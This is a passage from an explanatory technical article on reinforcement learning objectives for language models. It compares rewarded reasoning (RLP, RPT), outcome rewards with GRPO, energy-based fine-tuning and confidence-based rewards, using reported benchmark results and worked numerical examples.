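This is good evidence that rewarding thoughts can be a better use of computation than training on more text. But the estimate counts every token equally, and generating a token usually takes longer than processing an existing one. In a separate comparison, also by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, RLP scored 42.9% and RPT 35.7% with the same computation and the same number of rewarded tokens.

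The trained model's average score depended heavily on how long its thoughts could be. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited them to 64 tokens, the model averaged 11.5%, below the untrained base model's 34.0%. Its average reached 38.9% with 1,024 tokens and 42.2% with 2,048, but raising the limit to 4,096 made almost no difference.

Later training provides some of the same benefit as RLP. RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.8% to 61.3%. The versions with and without RLP then received the same further training, by imitation and by rewards for correct answers, and ended at 68.1% and 65.3%, which shrank the lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. RLP may mostly have taught the model things it would have learned later anyway, such as to think before it answers.

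### A cheaper alternative

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, tested whether ordinary next-token training could get as much out of the same text. They used a 30-billion-parameter base model, 421,000 short human solutions to competition problems, and 152,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 that ended in correct answers. They tried five ways of using this material, and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning for correct answers. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests after that last stage:

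| Training before the last stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Traces only | 59.0% |
| Short solutions, then traces | 51.7% |
| Traces, then RPT on the short solutions | 64.2% |
| Traces, then a similar method that predicts whole sentences | 63.6% |
| Traces and short solutions mixed together | 67.4% |

Rewarding thoughts worked better than leaving out the short solutions, but ordinary next-token loss on the mixture worked better still. Both thought-based methods also took more than 60 times as many processor hours.

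The model trained on the mixture looked like a failure until the last stage, averaging only 27.5% over nine tests while the others averaged between 46% and 49%. Tang and colleagues attribute its low average to the conflicting formats of the two kinds of text, which the last stage resolved. The parity experiment had the same pattern. Its model seemed to have learned little until a reward for correct answers made it use the longer format.

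They also found signs that RPT had taught little reasoning. At 2,048 of the uncertain positions that RPT selects, accuracy with a thought rose from 29% to 55% during training. But the model predicted about 48% of these tokens correctly without any thought, so by the end of training thinking added only about 7 points. The thoughts became shorter and settled into a few templates that completed the nearby text. Keeping them long and varied made the final results slightly worse. Adding RPT after the mixed training didn't help either. On one competition test, accuracy was 87.5% without it and 86.4% with it.

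Tang and colleagues didn't test RLP, whose finer-grained reward might have led to different thoughts. Their best method also depended on earlier rewards for correct answers, because they took traces from a reasoning model and discarded those with wrong answers.

### When only the answer counts

In outcome reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole solution without any author's text to predict, a program checks the result, and the solution receives a reward of 1 or 0. In the simplest versions, every token in the solution shares this reward. A token can gain probability only because solutions that contain it succeed more often, so the objective is fully non-myopic. The network still comes from earlier training on next-token prediction, and it still outputs one token at a time.

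The reward doesn't favour long solutions as such. Tsilivis and colleagues saw answers grow longer on parity and school mathematics, where writing out the steps made the model more accurate. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, limited solutions to 256 tokens, and their model learned to shorten them by merging several written steps into one.

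Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' account of the debate, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it often makes a model more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts without increasing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. A group that trained for longer, using a method called ProRL, reported that its model solved problems the base model had failed to solve in extensive sampling.

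A language model gives every text some probability, so how new an ability is after training is a matter of degree. If a base model writes a correct solution once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. If training raises the rate to one in four, it has a 99% chance of finding it in 16. Training has made a rare solution common, which would look like a new ability on most tests.

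Abdulsalam and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by using an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. A symbol can expand into a string, such as "b" into "dff", and the task is to reduce a long string to the symbol it came from. They trained a small transformer on texts that applied one rule per step, then rewarded it only for well-formed steps that ended in the right symbol. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule per step didn't fit within 256 tokens.

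Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 hardest. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It did so by combining rules. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", then "bae" reduces first to "bc" and then to "a". The trained model wrote these two steps as one, moving part of the serial computation from its written text into the network. Combined steps became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training.

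They compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct solutions, as STaR did in the parity task. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues think the results differ because the two methods use failures differently. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem succeed, and an invalid rewrite appears in one success and three failures. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares the successes with the failures and makes the rewrite less likely. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the failures and trains on the whole of the success that contains the rewrite, so the model learns to imitate the rewrite too.

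A larger, 4-billion-parameter language model behaved similarly when it learned to simplify logic circuits. After GRPO, it found short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. It also used its combined steps on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

These results suggest that outcome reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least in tasks built from simple, checkable steps. They are compatible with the evidence that it often amplifies abilities the model already has. If a solution needs five steps and the base model takes each correctly 10% of the time, it writes the whole solution once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step's success rate to 90%, it writes the whole solution 59% of the time. In the artificial language, 60% of the training problems could be solved with single steps, so the model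 could earn rewards for individual steps before it combined them. Its success also depended on whether the earlier next-token training had taught it to chain steps.

### Would a few hundred examples be enough?

habryka guessed that between a few hundred and a thousand examples of reinforcement learning would teach a model to restate its problem. None of these experiments measures this, and RLP's instructions even tell the model not to restate the question. But a simple calculation shows when his guess could be right.

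Suppose a model restates the problem in 1% of its attempts, and gets 60% of problems right when it does and 30% when it doesn't. If it trains only on its correct attempts, the odds of restating double each round. After seven rounds, it restates the problem 56% of the time. With 100 new problems per round, this takes 700 problems, which is within habryka's range. With eight attempts at each problem, the first round would include about eight restatements, and about five of those attempts would be correct, so chance would still affect the result.

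If restating raised accuracy only from 30% to 33%, the odds of restating would grow by 10% per round. The model would then need 49 rounds, or about 4,900 problems, to restate more than half the time, and random variation could easily hide such a small benefit.

The practice problems would also have to be long enough for forgetting to cause wrong answers, or the reward wouldn't favour restating. His estimate is therefore plausible for a habit the model already has and that makes a large difference. The evidence for small training sets is otherwise modest. Dong and colleagues trained on 256 problems, repeated 15 times, and raised accuracy by about two points. The combined steps in the artificial language, which were absent from the earlier training, took thousands of rounds to become common.

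### Matching whole continuations

Rewarding correct answers requires a way to check them, which most text doesn't provide. Some researchers instead compare the model's continuation of a text with the original. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) scores the match by how similar the network's hidden states are at each token, so a synonym can earn most of the reward.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, developed a version that also protects the model's variety, called energy-based fine-tuning. The trained model writes several continuations of a text, each eight tokens long. A frozen copy of the original model reads them and the true continuation, and turns each one into a long list of numbers, φ, taken from its middle layers. Training reduces the squared distance between two averages:

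‖ average φ of the model's continuations − average φ of true continuations ‖²

The reward for one continuation ŷ, when the true one is y, is

2 φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2 φ(ŷ) · (average φ of the model's other continuations)

The first term rewards similarity to the true text, and the second penalises similarity to what the model already writes. Suppose there are two possible continuations, which authors write 60% and 40% of the time, and φ records which one occurs. If the model writes the first 90% of the time, the average reward is 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6 for that continuation and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the other. Training therefore moves the model back towards 60%. Without the second term, the rewards would be 1.2 and 0.8, and the model would learn to write only the first.

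If φ captures enough about the text, the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule for whole continuations, so an ideal predictor would end up with the true probabilities. A bounded model can end up with different ones, because its early tokens now affect the score of its later ones. In the example with step S, suppose that φ records separately whether a text contains S and whether its answer is correct. The distance is then smallest when the model writes S about 28% of the time, compared with 10% for human authors, which would raise its accuracy from 55% to 64%. This is a modest version of the trade-off that habryka described, in which an early token departs from the text because that improves the score of a later one.

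Jelassi and colleagues compared the method with next-token training and with reinforcement learning that gave a reward when a program passed its tests. The results below are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming questions. They measured cross-entropy on human-style solutions the model hadn't seen.

| Training | Accuracy, most probable tokens | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts | Cross-entropy |
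|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Next-token loss | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reward for passing tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's programming but made it much worse at predicting the reference solutions. Its cross-entropy on them rose from 0.338 to 0.774, which means the geometric mean probability it gave the true token fell by about 35%. A program can pass its tests without resembling the reference, so the reward did nothing to preserve the original probabilities. Cross-entropy was much lower, at 0.389, when reinforcement learning followed a round of next-token training.

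Surprisingly, energy-based fine-tuning achieved a lower next-token loss than next-token training, which minimises that loss directly. Jelassi and colleagues usually added a small amount of next-token loss to their method's objective, but the method still reached a loss of about 0.25 without it. Both objectives have the same ideal solution, so the advantage must come from how the methods learn from limited data. They gave every method two passes over the data rather than equal computation, and each update is slower when the model has to generate text. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the method's value at larger scales is unknown.

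### Rewarding confidence

A model can also provide its own reward. Hatamizadeh and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal to use a model's confidence in its answers as the reward, which requires neither human text nor a checker. If such a reward covers the model's own text, it directly encourages the model to make that text predictable, which next-token loss doesn't do.

In the made-up language where "Bx" has a probability of 40% and each of ten other texts has 6%, a model with the exact probabilities has an average log-probability of −2.05 on its own texts. "Bx" scores −0.92 and the others score −2.81, so training on this reward makes "Bx" more common. That raises its score further, until the model writes only "Bx" and gets the maximum score of zero. Jelassi and colleagues make the same criticism of rewards based on a model's own likelihood, which make already probable texts more probable without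 necessarily covering more of the true ones.

A penalty for moving away from the original model can stop this collapse partway. If a fixed copy of the original model does the scoring, the result is the power distribution from the work on sampling.

Rewarding the probability of a known correct answer avoids the collapse, because the model can't choose the answer it is scored on. *GeneralThinker* (2026) keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its final answer with the correct one, and uses the log-probability of that correct answer as the reward:

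r = ln p(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning)

This reward applies RLP's idea to the answer instead of the next word. It also distinguishes between failures. If two lines of reasoning both end in wrong answers but give the correct one probabilities of 1% and 30%, a checker gives both 0, while this reward gives them −4.6 and −1.2. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that the logarithm is practical for long answers because their probabilities can become vanishingly small. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of less than 1 in 30,000. The survey also warns that some of the apparent gains from such rewards may come from shorter reasoning rather than from reasoning that is better throughout.
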